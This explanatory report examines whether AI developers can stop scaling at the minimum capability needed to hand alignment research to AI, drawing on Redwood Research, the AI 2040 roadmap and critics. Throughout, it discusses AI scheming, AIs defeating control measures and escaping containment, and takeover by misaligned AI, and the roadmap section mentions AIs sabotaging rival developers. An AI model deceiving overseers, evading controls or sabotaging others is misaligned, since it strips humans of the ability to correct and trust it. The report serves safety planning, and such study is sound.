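# Can developers stop at the least capable AI that can do alignment research?

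## What stopping at the least capable adequate AI means

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check whether they do. A growing number of plans for advanced AI assume that AI systems will eventually do this research themselves, because safety work has to keep pace with AI capabilities. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can safely use improves the methods for keeping the next generation safe. If AI labour drives only the first loop, while safety work depends on a small number of human researchers, developers will soon have systems they cannot control unless they slow down a great deal.

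In the furthest-reaching version of the idea, a handoff, AI systems do nearly all alignment research and make the related strategic decisions, and humans no longer check each result. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this deference. The AIs would build and align their own successors, deal with outside threats such as less careful rivals, and decide when to move to a more capable generation. A handoff can also be partial, for example if humans keep making the strategic decisions while AIs take over the experiments.

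Stopping here is temporary. The developer stops raising general capability, works on making its existing AI trustworthy and useful, and then hands over to it. The AI may well then decide to build something stronger. Redwood Research hopes that the first AI need not be perfect, because a good enough one would make its successor better aligned and wiser than itself, and each successor would do the same for the next. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this "Basin of Good Deference" exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach.

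### Why a weaker system

Proponents of handing over near the minimum argue, but have not demonstrated, that once a system can do the work at all, extra general capability adds more danger than benefit. Redwood Research thinks a less capable AI is less likely to be scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend while appearing cooperative), partly because the reasoning it can do out of human sight is less complicated. Overseers can follow more of what it does, which should make it easier to train it to try hard on tasks they cannot check. A weaker AI is also easier to contain, would do less damage if stolen, and would leave people some chance of recovering if it turned out hostile, though Redwood would not count on that chance. If a weaker AI is enough, the handoff can also come sooner, giving the AI more time to work before other dangers arrive. The argument depends on where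 extra capability begins to make a good handoff harder. Redwood guesses, with uncertainty, that this point is not far above the minimum.

Redwood Research mostly rejects the objection that a smarter AI would get through the work faster. Humans will probably need at least a few months to satisfy themselves that a handoff is safe, and that wait takes up most of the schedule whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than humans. An AI no smarter than the best human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than they do. If the first AI proves too slow, it can study whether to hand the work to a more capable one. This argument fails if aligning successors takes long, inefficient work that only a smarter AI could shorten, which Redwood considers possible but unlikely.

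The idea is older than these plans. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, an entry on an AI alignment wiki last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2017, starts from the claim that a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous. It concludes that the first artificial general intelligence should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents later ones from destroying the world six months afterward. "Least dangerous" here means the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky in the ordinary way. For example, searching for strategies across every possible domain is dangerous, so the AI's designers should make such searches rare, visible and subject to permission.

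Today's proposals keep the minimality principle's instinct but minimise general capability instead of dangerous kinds of thinking. They also differ from Yudkowsky's view of who should solve alignment. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held, at least as of early 2024, that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting the technical problem. So someone can accept the minimality principle and still reject the plan to give alignment research to a minimal AI.

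### The lower and upper limits

The minimum adequate level is the lowest general capability at which an AI, if also aligned, could take over alignment research. The acceptable range runs from there up to the highest level at which a handoff still seems acceptably safe. The lower limit depends on the AI's competence, while the upper limit depends on how good a developer's alignment methods are and how much risk the developer will accept, so two developers could have the same minimum but quite different ranges.

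The most explicit attempt to pin these limits down is the alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* is a recommended scenario, not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap, a self-described very rough draft, deals mostly with a less fortunate world in which governments do not step in and a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company has only that long to work on safety before a rival overtakes it.

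Min-H AI, short for minimum handoff, is the roadmap's name for an AI capable enough overall for a handoff if it were also sufficiently aligned. It must at least be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. The definition allows narrow improvements to particular skills if they don't raise general ability. It doesn't require that the developer has aligned the model or learned to get good work out of it, so a Min-H model can still be unfit for a handoff. The roadmap recommends pausing at this level of capability by default. How capable such a system would be is very unclear. One of the roadmap's two writers, who called himself pretty uncertain, gave an 80% interval of 5 to 100 times for how much it would accelerate AI research.

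Max-C AI, short for maximum controllable, is the most capable AI that can still be controlled. Control, in this literature, means precautions such as monitoring and restricted access that should hold even if the AI is hostile. Above Max-C, either the AI can defeat the precautions or their burden outweighs the value of its work. The roadmap predicts that Max-C lies above Min-H but marks this as uncertain. If the order were reversed, a developer would lose the ability to contain its AI before the AI was good enough to take over alignment research. An AI above Max-C can still be acceptable after a full handoff, because nobody is containing it by then and its trustworthiness is what matters. Control matters before the handoff, when the developer needs to study the system and put it to work without yet trusting it.

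Carlsmith divides levels of AI capability a little differently. In his "sweet spot", AI systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the risk, if people can get that work out of them, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures widen this zone. Above it is the "spicy zone", where the AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them choosing not to. He treats this vulnerability as a matter of degree, growing as the AIs gain more routes to power, easier routes, and routes that require fewer AIs to act together.

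For alignment research, he uses a milestone called the "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), a term he credits to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. It means an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. Reaching it does not imply a handoff, since humans may go on checking the AI's work as they would a colleague's. A developer could get a great deal of research from an alignment MVP and still be some way from an AI it could leave in charge of strategy.

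### How new capability reaches a developer

Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in stages. The first large stage is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. Pretraining takes many thousands of chips weeks or months, and the developer largely decides the run's size before it starts. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Much of a modern model's skill at coding and multi-step reasoning comes from this stage, and a developer can put one pretrained base through several rounds of it to make a series of models.

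During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that staff can test or use. When training ends, the developer runs fuller tests, often uses the model internally for a time, and then releases it to customers, sometimes with safeguards that limit its more dangerous abilities. The developer therefore has a new level of capability weeks or months before the public does, and the risks that worry Redwood Research and Carlsmith start when the developer first has it.

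Capability builds up gradually within a training run, but developers plan, budget and make decisions one run at a time, and a large run has to wait until enough chips exist. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, illustrates this with a fictional company that has trained its latest model with 10^27 computing operations. Once new data centres open, it can train the next model with 10^28 operations in 150 days, a tenfold increase. Because the scenario is fiction, it isn't evidence of how much capability would rise as a result.

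A step is the rise in capability from one model a developer trains to the next, and overshoot is the amount by which the system it ends up with exceeds the minimum adequate level. Suppose the minimum adequate level is 100, the top of the acceptable range is 120, and the developer's current model is at 95. A step of 15 takes it to 110, an overshoot of 10, which is within the range. A step of 40 takes it to 135, so the developer goes from a model that could not do alignment research to one it should not hand that research to. A step can skip the range only if it is larger than the range is wide, and whether it does depends on where the developer starts. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere within one step below the minimum, the chance that such a step lands in the range is the width of the range divided by the size of the step, which for a step of 40 is 20/40, or one half.

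### Capability has many dimensions

Putting capability on one scale is a convenience, and Carlsmith does it too. A commenter on his essay called it an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one in a toy model. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz instead describes a space with a separate dimension for every ability. Some combinations of abilities pass a threshold where an AI would be very useful, and some pass another where it would be catastrophically dangerous. He calls the region between the two thresholds the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". It holds systems with spiky profiles, strong at some things and weak at others.

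Real models have had such uneven profiles. In early 2025, when Mateusz was writing, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally, even with the method explained to it. Models no longer fail in those particular ways. The unevenness matters for alignment research because the field mixes very different kinds of work. Much of it is coding and experiments, where results soon show whether an idea was any good. Other parts depend on argument, such as judging whether a new training method has a flaw that will only appear in a stronger system, or whether test results justify trusting a model. Experiments can't settle these questions quickly, and training works best where somebody can score the answers, so a model can be adequate at coding but not at conceptual research.

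Redwood Research lists what a handoff would need beyond the ability to automate AI research: skill on messy conceptual tasks, foresight about safety problems, sound strategic judgment where feedback is poor, and what it calls wisdom. If these come late, the least capable adequate AI may already be far beyond human ability at everything else by the time it has them all. The roadmap notes that Min-H could come with a huge speedup of AI research if models turn out to be comparatively bad at conceptual work. Carlsmith also worries that AI could automate capability research well before it can automate safety research, which would give the capability loop a head start.

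An AI that learned from scarce data as efficiently as the best human experts could also train on vastly more data than any human meets in a lifetime, so it might quickly become superhuman in most fields. If a handoff requires that level of general learning ability, even the least capable adequate AI would be extremely powerful. Redwood Research tentatively thinks a handoff doesn't require it, because AIs can compensate by using more data and working in greater numbers.

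One remedy is to train the lagging skills deliberately, so that developers can hand off alignment research to an AI with lower general capability. Redwood favours this but cautions that broader work of this kind also speeds up AI progress overall. It is unclear how far developers can shape an AI's mix of skills. Mateusz is optimistic about confining AI to useful and safe combinations of skills, but he excludes alignment research as a whole from his proposal and would allow only subtasks that humans can oversee or verify. He argues that people understand the field too poorly to put reliable bounds on what an AI working in it might do.

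### What can go wrong

A developer that wants to stop at the minimum therefore has to manage three things it doesn't fully control. One is how much more capable each new model is than the last. If a single training run can take the developer past the whole acceptable range, intending to stop doesn't help, because the developer never builds the model it meant to stop at. Carlsmith raises a similar concern that his own "sweet spot" could be so narrow, relative to the speed of progress, that developers pass through it before they can use it. Others doubt that such a zone exists.

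Testing errors can also make a developer overshoot. A model's test performance depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning used to bring out its best performance, and a test with poor elicitation understates what the model can do. Suppose the developer that moved from 95 to 110 on the invented scale uses tests that read 12 points low. The model at 110 scores 98, so the developer concludes that it needs one more step, and the next step of 15 takes it to 125, above the range. The developer overshoots even though every step was short enough. In the worst case, the overshoot is close to the length of a step plus the size of the error.

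Unlike in that example, the developer will not know where 100 lies. Redwood Research says "we don't really know" what level of alignment and skill would be enough, and offers parity with top human experts in safety research as a reasonable target. Those experts disagree strongly about what should be done. If an AI produced a correct but unfamiliar argument about the safety of its successor, the people judging it might be unable to tell it from a plausible mistake, and they would have chosen not to build a more capable AI that could.

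## The plan to stop at the minimum, and its exceptions

The fullest case for stopping near the minimum is Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny's Redwood Research essay on deference. They would hand over to AIs "only a bit above" the capability needed to automate safety research, its implementation and the strategy around it. They place this level somewhat above the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone in *AI 2027*, so a developer who follows their advice would stop well after AI has transformed its own research.

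Their reasoning depends on two risks that change as capability rises. The first is that the AI, though not hostile, does the job badly, for example by choosing a poor strategy or producing safety research that looks sound but isn't. The second is that the AI is scheming. If extra capability reduced the first risk faster than it raised the second, a developer should keep increasing capability until the two rates matched. Greenblatt and Stastny accept this framing but expect the rates to be hard to estimate, both now and when somebody has to decide. They still favour stopping early, because they expect the first risk to stop falling, and then to rise, soon after the minimum. If they are right, both risks rise from there, and a developer gains nothing by increasing capability further.

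They also distrust the companies that would make the decision. A company has reasons to keep scaling and can use safety as an excuse. Handing over sounds more alarming than training a stronger model, so a company may delay the handover while it keeps training stronger models. It may also irrationally deploy a model it can't contain, even after its own tests have shown scheming. A strong default of stopping near the minimum guards against these errors, and would be worth having even if the technically best stopping point were somewhat higher.

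Greenblatt and Stastny write mainly about a developer in a rush, who cannot get years for human research. They call a rushed handover hugely risky and would much rather have the time. Most of the essay also assumes that the developer has dealt with scheming separately, although a lower chance of scheming is one of their main reasons for preferring a weaker AI. For a careful developer with months of lead, they think schemers probably account for most of the remaining risk. So the essay is strongest as advice on where to stop for a developer who will hand over anyway, and it gives much less reason to think the handover would be safe.

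### Would a stronger AI finish sooner?

Greenblatt's reply to those who would wait for a faster AI is that human preparation takes up most of the schedule. This is true in some cases but not others, depending on three quantities. Let H be the months people need to prepare a safe handover, W the work the AI must then do, measured in months at human speed, and s the AI's speed relative to humans. The whole job takes H + W/s months.

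Suppose H is 3 months and W is 20 months. The figure for W fits a guess in the Redwood Research essay that the first AIs may do only a year or two of serial work before they build noticeably more capable ones. At 20 times human speed, the job takes four months. At 500 times, it takes slightly more than three, so making the AI 25 times faster shortens the schedule by about a quarter. Greenblatt cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took.

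The reply depends heavily on W, though. If 25 years of human work remained, the AI would need 15 months at 20 times human speed and under three weeks at 500 times, so a developer with a one-year lead would have good reason to want the faster system. In that case, Greenblatt would let the first AI decide whether to pass the work to a stronger successor. The answer to the speed argument therefore depends on the first AI being good enough to make that judgment, and on the basin of good deference described earlier existing. Greenblatt also grants that the argument needs AIs that run much faster than people, which he expects.

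Greenblatt allows that a developer might do best to train a system substantially above the minimum, use it for safety research under tight control before the handover, and still hand over to a system near the minimum. This would make sense for research that a more capable AI could do much better and whose results people can verify. He does not trust AI companies to judge well when these conditions hold.

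### Four phases and one planned stop

Greenblatt also wrote the *AI 2040* alignment roadmap, with Thomas Larsen, so it applies the same view rather than independently supporting it. In the plan, a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, though by default it leans towards proceeding. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four phases.

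1. Preparation has already begun. It lasts until AI multiplies the labour going into AI research by more than three, or can do virtually all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company had in early 2025. Until then, the roadmap treats AIs as too weak to pose major existential dangers directly.
2. In the second phase, mitigation and elicitation, scheming becomes plausible and schemers could do serious damage, but the AIs are also very useful for safety work. The company keeps scaling while it contains its models and draws as much research from them as it can.
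3. The pause begins, by default, when the company has an AI at Min-H. The company stops raising general capability and works on alignment, on the narrow skills a handover needs, and on tests of whether a handover would go well.
4. After the handover, the AIs manage further development. They must go on aligning their successors while staying ahead of rivals, or find a way to stall the rivals through a deal, regulation or sabotage. They could also give competitors an alignment method cheap enough to adopt.

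The company has reason to pause longer if it finds signs of scheming or makes slow progress towards a trustworthy AI, and to pause for less time if a rival is catching up. It should use most of its lead in this phase but leave some for the AIs. Redwood Research guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

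These figures are hard to reconcile with the lower end of the roadmap's range. People need at least a few months to prepare the handover and the AIs need perhaps one more, so a lead of one or two months is too short for both. Greenblatt and Larsen propose that the company gain time by using AI labour to build technology for verifying international agreements and to persuade governments that a longer delay is worthwhile. Whether this works depends on governments, which the developer doesn't control.

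A company that pauses near Min-H instead of today gets more safety research from each month of the pause, because its AI is more capable, and people can study systems closer to the ones they will eventually have to trust. For the second phase, Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up by less than AI research in general, because safety work is harder to check. In one estimate, he calculates the safety speed-up by raising the general speed-up to the power of 0.6. A threefold general speed-up then speeds up safety research by a factor of about 1.9, and a fifteenfold one by about 5.1, so a month of pausing at the later point yields more than twice as much safety research.

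The right place to pause also depends on how much delay is available. With only a little time, Greenblatt and Stastny would spend a larger share of it at the highest capability the developer can make somewhat safe. With ten years, they would slow down throughout and pause for longer just before the handover. With decades, they would consider slowing or pausing straight away and pursuing other routes, such as enhancing human intelligence. A late pause is therefore a recommendation for a poor situation, and it is sound only if the danger on the way to Min-H stays fairly low. That is mostly a premise of the roadmap, and it depends on the company's ability to contain its models.

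Greenblatt and Larsen write that even under this plan, the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because the company has so little time. Their draft describes what they would recommend with limited resources, but they expect companies to scale too far in practice.

### When to stop earlier, and when to keep scaling

The roadmap has three main cases for slowing before Min-H. The first is when the company's precautions might not hold against the next, smarter AI, which makes the present one a natural place to stop. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control at the earlier stages, because an early pause uses up time that the handover will need. The second is an unusually long lead, which would let the company pause both before Min-H and at it. They think this is unlikely when the lead is at most a year.

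The third case is poor security. Suppose Chinese developers advance mainly by obtaining leaked American models and algorithms. An American slowdown then slows them too, so American companies lose almost none of their lead. They could move at the speed China would manage on its own, which gives everybody more time to prepare for the handover. They might never stop, or they might match China's pace until Min-H and only then use their lead for a full pause.

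There are more reasons to go past Min-H without handing over:

- The capability of the AIs might be what limits preparation for the handover. Stronger AIs would then help, provided the company could still control them. Greenblatt and Larsen currently doubt that this will apply, since output from a smarter AI would have to wait until people understood it. This is the reply to the speed argument again, now applied to work before the handover.
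- The company might have a method that it is confident will prevent scheming up to some level above Min-H, while other preparations remain unfinished. Scaling up to that level would then probably be a good trade. They suspect scheming itself will be the main obstacle, in which case the situation won't arise.
- The company might be planning an exit other than a handover. It might want stronger AIs to hold rivals back by military means or sabotage, or to speed up whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, so that human minds could work at AI speeds. On such a route it might continue up to Max-C.
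- The company might be training stronger AIs whatever its safety staff advise. The staff could then need to wait for a more capable model to finish even basic preparation.

Some of these exceptions are easier to abuse than others. A company can test its controls against a model it already has, and a failure gives it a definite reason to stop. But to decide whether a smarter AI would speed up safety research, the company has to make a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet and that it wants to build. Greenblatt and Stastny trust a company's own judgment least in cases like this.

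Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a more drastic option, in which the leader stops scaling, lets its rivals overtake it and gives its safety methods to whichever rival takes the lead. Giving up its lead would be a credible signal that the danger is real. They think chief executives would block this plan, and a rival might not use the methods well.

### The premise that progress is gradual

A company can't pause at Min-H if one training run carries it past the whole acceptable range, so the optimistic view depends on AI improving in smaller steps. Paul Christiano made an influential case for this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that before anybody builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one.

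Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind rely on a more precise version, which they call approximate continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as computation, research effort and data increase. They assume nothing about the pace in calendar time. If AI automates research, research effort might grow explosively, and capabilities could rise sharply within weeks while still following the same trend relative to that effort. In that case, they expect AI to help with safety planning, so that the thinking spent on precautions grows as well.

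The assumption allows for some surprises. Shah and colleagues can accept a sudden improvement as long as it doesn't take a model from completely incapable to reliable on a task in one jump. Surprises must also be rare, and each must be confined to a narrow skill, so that the skills that did not improve still limit what the AI can do in the real world. To support the assumption, they cite a search by Katja Grace and colleagues through the history of technology, which found several advances that each matched more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but found that such jumps were rare. Shah and colleagues also report that performance on individual tasks almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. They consider it unlikely, but do not rule out, that a radically new training method could start from a much higher baseline.

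Shah and colleagues want enough predictability to build safeguards in advance for the capabilities of the next several rounds of scaling. A developer who does that has succeeded by their standard, even if each round brings a big improvement. A developer who plans to stop at the minimum also needs one of the models to fall within the acceptable range of capability.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has argued against a much earlier pause on the grounds that progress is gradual. He thought the evidence mostly ruled out AIs becoming seriously dangerous before they double the speed of research, as some people expect. In his view, AIs were improving at research skills such as software engineering and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or good at covert sabotage. Both misalignment and the capacity for sabotage would have to increase suddenly for AIs to become seriously dangerous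 that early. Another participant in the discussion guessed the opposite, objecting that the harmlessness of existing AIs is little evidence about an AI able to double the speed of the alignment research that matters.

Kwa acknowledged that good tests of alignment did not exist and that benchmarks for research judgment were weak. He also thought that in any given year AIs might begin to reason in a form people cannot read. He would change his mind if research judgment stagnated while misaligned behaviour became more frequent or more extreme. Even if he is right, his argument covers only the period until research speed doubles. Larsen's interval for the research speed-up at Min-H, the roadmap's stopping point, is 5 to 100 times, and trends that hold up to a doubling may not hold beyond it.

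### Continuity in compute and continuity between releases

Even if capability rises smoothly with inputs, the steps between models can be large. A developer chooses how much more computing power to put into the next model, and a large increase can make that model much more capable than the last.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates how real models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rise with the logarithm of compute. Its regression gives a slope of roughly 6.5. The paper uses the slope as an elasticity, which implies natural logarithms, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The company in *AI 2027* that went from 10^27 to 10^28 operations would gain those 15 points in one run. It could have trained three or four intermediate models along the way, but that would have taken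 more compute and time. Nobody knows where on the index the minimum adequate level lies, so the regression can't show whether a 15-point jump would skip the acceptable range.

Automated research would make the inputs grow faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort. AI research effort grows 5-fold a year on average in its conservative scenario and 25-fold in its aggressive one. For a developer that trains a new model every six months, the effort behind each model would be 2.2 times that behind the last in the first scenario and 5 times in the second. Even if capability followed these inputs exactly, as Shah and colleagues assume, it could still rise by much larger amounts from model to model than it does today.

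The equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying pauses in AI development, show how uneven the steps can become. They represent capability as a number F, from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientific ability in every field. F grows at a rate φ(F)(xK)^ε, where K is the total stock of computing power, x is the share devoted to capability research, and ε is 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) rises exponentially with F, so research at F = 1 goes ten times as fast as at F = 0 with the same compute.

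This model is continuous, but a developer could still skip over the acceptable range. Suppose compute stays fixed and the developer produces four AI models at equal intervals on the way from 0 to 1. The equation puts them at about 0.11, 0.26, 0.49 and 1, so the last step is more than four times the first. If the acceptable range ran from 0.5 to 0.7, the third model would fall just short of it and the fourth would far exceed it. The paper's calibration has compute doubling every six months, which would make the last step even larger.

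A developer could avoid this by training models more often as progress speeds up, but it would have to notice the acceleration in time and pay for the extra runs. Stopping is easier in theory, because setting x to zero halts F wherever it is, including at exactly 0.5. But a real developer learns what a model can do only after training and testing it, and by then F has already moved.

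## The argument that developers will pass the minimum

A developer that learns what a model can do only after training it may go past the minimum and beyond the acceptable range before noticing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect something like this because they think AI will cross the human range of ability quickly. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend stopping near the minimum but expect companies to go past it, for reasons that have more to do with management than with AI.

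### Abrupt gains

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky expects general AI to pass human ability, as AlphaZero did in Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. After about a day, and without studying any human games, it had passed everything people had worked out about Go. The lack of human teachers did not slow its progress at human level. A developer who wants an AI about as good as the best human researchers therefore can't count on progress slowing down there.

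AlphaZero did pass through intermediate levels of play, so the example mainly shows how briefly a system can stay near human level. AlphaZero also had an exact simulation of Go and a clear result at the end of every game, while much of alignment research can't be scored this way. The example is therefore more relevant to skills that a program can score, such as coding, than to judging whether a successor AI is safe.

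In the same list, Yudkowsky writes that he sees no way for everybody to stay with weak AI and safe problems. He argues that people have to solve alignment at some minimum level of strength and difficulty, and that failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. If he is right, a developer can't find the top of the acceptable range by going past it and then correcting the mistake.

Soares made a related argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems begin to work very well in domains far from their training, including domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He also expects that their alignment won't carry over. For a developer near the minimum, the next model would then be much more capable than the last, and the tests that the last model passed would give little evidence of how the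 new one behaves.

Soares says he is summarising this view there rather than arguing for it. The dispute has since centred largely on an analogy with human evolution, in which one species quickly gained abilities far beyond those of its relatives. Quintin Pope rejects the analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He argues that evolution used its computation very inefficiently, which left large gains for any process that could get around this inefficiency. Humans did so when they became able to pass significant knowledge from one generation to the next. He sees no reason to expect a similar jump from AI unless AI research has the same inefficiency.

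A reader who commented on this essay under its other title, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, suggested another way a jump could happen. Models gained little from going over the same data again, and the reader expected endless training on their own outputs to go wrong. But the reader thought somebody would eventually get AI to learn stably by itself, and that progress could then be fast. This warning is more useful than the evolution analogy because a developer can watch for it.

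*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, compares Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. A handoff removes most of that supervision, so evidence that alignment holds up well in supervised models is weaker evidence about a model that has just taken over the research.

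Yudkowsky has conceded some ground to the gradual view. In late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favoured Christiano's position. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and thought that view was close to Christiano's.

### Whether any AI is both safe and adequate

Smooth progress helps developers stop in time only if there is a safe level of capability to stop at. In an online essay from October 2025, one critic of the handoff plan argues that no AI can be both clever enough to solve alignment and too weak to rebel. The critic starts with Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people do on computers. The critic argues that such AIs, if they were as fast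 and numerous as today's models, might already be able to take over the world.

The critic also thinks that nobody could keep AIs that do alignment research ignorant of their own goals. Human instructions always contain conflicts and gaps. An AI that asked a person about every trade-off would get nothing done, so it has to judge which ones are substantial enough to ask about and become good at reconciling competing aims. If it then spends the equivalent of years studying what motivates AIs, it will very probably notice where its own goals differ from what its developers intended, and wonder why it should help them.

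The argument is less developed for weaker AIs. The critic quotes a colleague who says that even if a suitable level exists, it is too small a target to hit safely with current tools, and adds that the leading companies would go straight past it. The critic also suspects that any AI able to solve alignment could escape control, which in the roadmap's terms would put Max-C below Min-H, but leaves that argument for later.

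Greenblatt replied in the comments, conceding that an AI fit to take over all safety work could, almost by definition, seize power if it were hostile. His plan does not depend on that AI being too weak to do so. Before the handoff, developers would use less capable AIs under control measures, getting useful work from them even if they are misaligned. He thinks people could use that extra labour to align an AI only slightly better than top human experts well enough to hand over to it. He also thinks it reasonably likely that AIs at that level would not scheme even if developers made no special effort to prevent it.

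The critic and Greenblatt disagree about whether a weaker AI is easier to align. The critic says that nobody knows how to give an AI specific goals, whether it is weak or strong, and that a method good enough for a weak AI would mostly work for a superintelligence too. Greenblatt is aiming for less than a full match with human values. He wants an AI that accepts correction and robustly pursues the intended aims while it does safety research and manages the situation.

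The critic gives a weak answer to the question of why the AI would have misaligned goals at all. The critic says the premise implies it, since a developer who could build a powerful AI without such goals would not need AI to solve alignment. But Greenblatt is describing a developer who can align an AI at about human level and doesn't know how to align a much stronger one. Greenblatt's "reasonably likely" is a personal estimate, though, and he says that even a substantial effort by the leading company might not make the situation safe. The critic's essay is therefore a good objection to relying on an AI's weakness, but it doesn't show that the acceptable range is empty.

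Other readers pointed out that an AI could be safe and still not be adequate. One compared alignment to an excavation that might be all sand, which many workers can clear, or sand over bedrock, which only breakthroughs of genius can get through. In the second case, AIs as good as ordinary experts could clear only the sand, so the minimum capability needed would be much higher. Another reader mentioned Agent-3, a fictional model in *AI 2027* that is misaligned without being hostile. It tries to align its successor and fails. One participant attributed the failure partly to Agent-3's inability to tell success from failure.

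### When an adequate AI is already very powerful

An AI might be far above human level in other ways by the time it reaches the minimum. One reason is that the work may require an AI to learn from scarce data as efficiently as the best human experts. A thousand copies of such an AI, running 30 times faster than a person and pooling what they learned, would collect 30,000 years of experience in one calendar year. Redwood Research considers a version of this scenario in which the AI becomes far better than people in less than a month, with limited computing power. In that case, a developer that stopped training at exactly the minimum could still have a much stronger AI a month later, unless it also stopped the AI from learning.

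The problem doesn't arise if a handoff doesn't require this ability, as Redwood Research tentatively guesses. Learning that efficiently might also take so many resources that an AI could do it only occasionally, on the tasks that need it, and so wouldn't become superhuman at everything else. If neither of these holds, Redwood doesn't have a solution, and it says this possibility makes a handoff look substantially less attractive than other options.

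The other reason is that conceptual research may lag. Quick feedback is scarce, and Greenblatt and Larsen point out that AIs are good at producing text that looks like valid philosophy but isn't. Good judgment about which safety questions to pursue is a niche skill, so skill gained elsewhere may not carry over. Commercial pressure doesn't help much, because customers can't easily compare AIs on conceptual projects that would take people a decade.

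If these skills arrive last, AI research will already be very fast when they do. A public summary of the roadmap puts the speed-up at Min-H somewhat higher than Larsen's 5 to 100 times, with a median of about 40. At 40 times today's pace, a year of progress would take about nine days. Shortages of computing power would lengthen this, perhaps by a lot, but a developer might still have only days or weeks to notice that its AI is adequate and stop. Under Greenblatt's 0.6-power rule, safety research would speed up only about ninefold, and he expects it to fall slightly further behind at these levels.

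Redwood Research adds a more extreme possibility, which it considers unlikely. AIs might be able to take over before they can do all the safety work, since takeover may not require every skill that alignment research does. There would then be no acceptable range, however small the developer's steps were.

Training conceptual skills directly would shorten the lag, but some of the improvement would probably carry over to scheming, since an AI that reasons better about strategy can also plan a deception better. Only part of it should carry over, because a schemer also has to hide its reasoning, which is a different skill. So this training probably helps, but a developer can't be sure how much of the benefit will remain.

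### How delay forces further scaling

Even a developer with an adequate AI may delay handing alignment research over to it. Suppose a rival will catch up in six months, the remaining work would take human researchers 50 years, and the AI, counting all its copies, works 100 times faster than they do. It would finish in six months. If managers spend two months deciding whether to trust it, four months remain and the AI would have to work 150 times faster than people. The developer then has a good argument for training a stronger model. If that takes another two months, the new model must work 300 times faster, and nobody has had time to check whether it is safe.

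This loop depends on how much work there is. One analysis of Greenblatt's argument assumes that the work exceeds the available time by a factor of 100 to 500, but its writer admits to having no evidence for that figure. If the work would take 20 months at human speed, as in the earlier speed example, an AI working 100 times faster would finish in six days, and a two-month delay would not force anyone to scale. The delay could also turn out well if the rival had setbacks or a government stepped in.

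In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen forecast that companies will tend to scale past both Min-H and Max-C, and will also hand off too late because of a misplaced wish to keep people in the loop. They don't expect most companies to hand off deliberately. Instead, they expect capabilities to keep rising until people are too slow to follow what is happening and the AIs are running things in practice. This change may go unnoticed because no one decides to make it.

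Passing the minimum that way would be particularly bad, because above Max-C the company's precautions no longer contain the AI, and the company has not yet done the work that would justify trusting it. Greenblatt and Larsen would prefer companies to measure the thresholds, watch for when they cross them, and then hand over deliberately if that looks better than the alternatives. Their forecast is a judgment about how companies behave and is not based on data. But they support the plan, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how often companies will ignore it.

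### How the errors add up

The following illustration is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. If each new model is D points more capable than the last, and the minimum adequate level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two consecutive models, the first adequate model exceeds the minimum by 0 to D points, or D/2 on average. If the acceptable range extends W points above the minimum, and W is smaller than D, the chance that this model misses the range is 1 − W/D. With D = 4 and W = 3, the average overshoot is 2 points and the chance of a miss is 25%.

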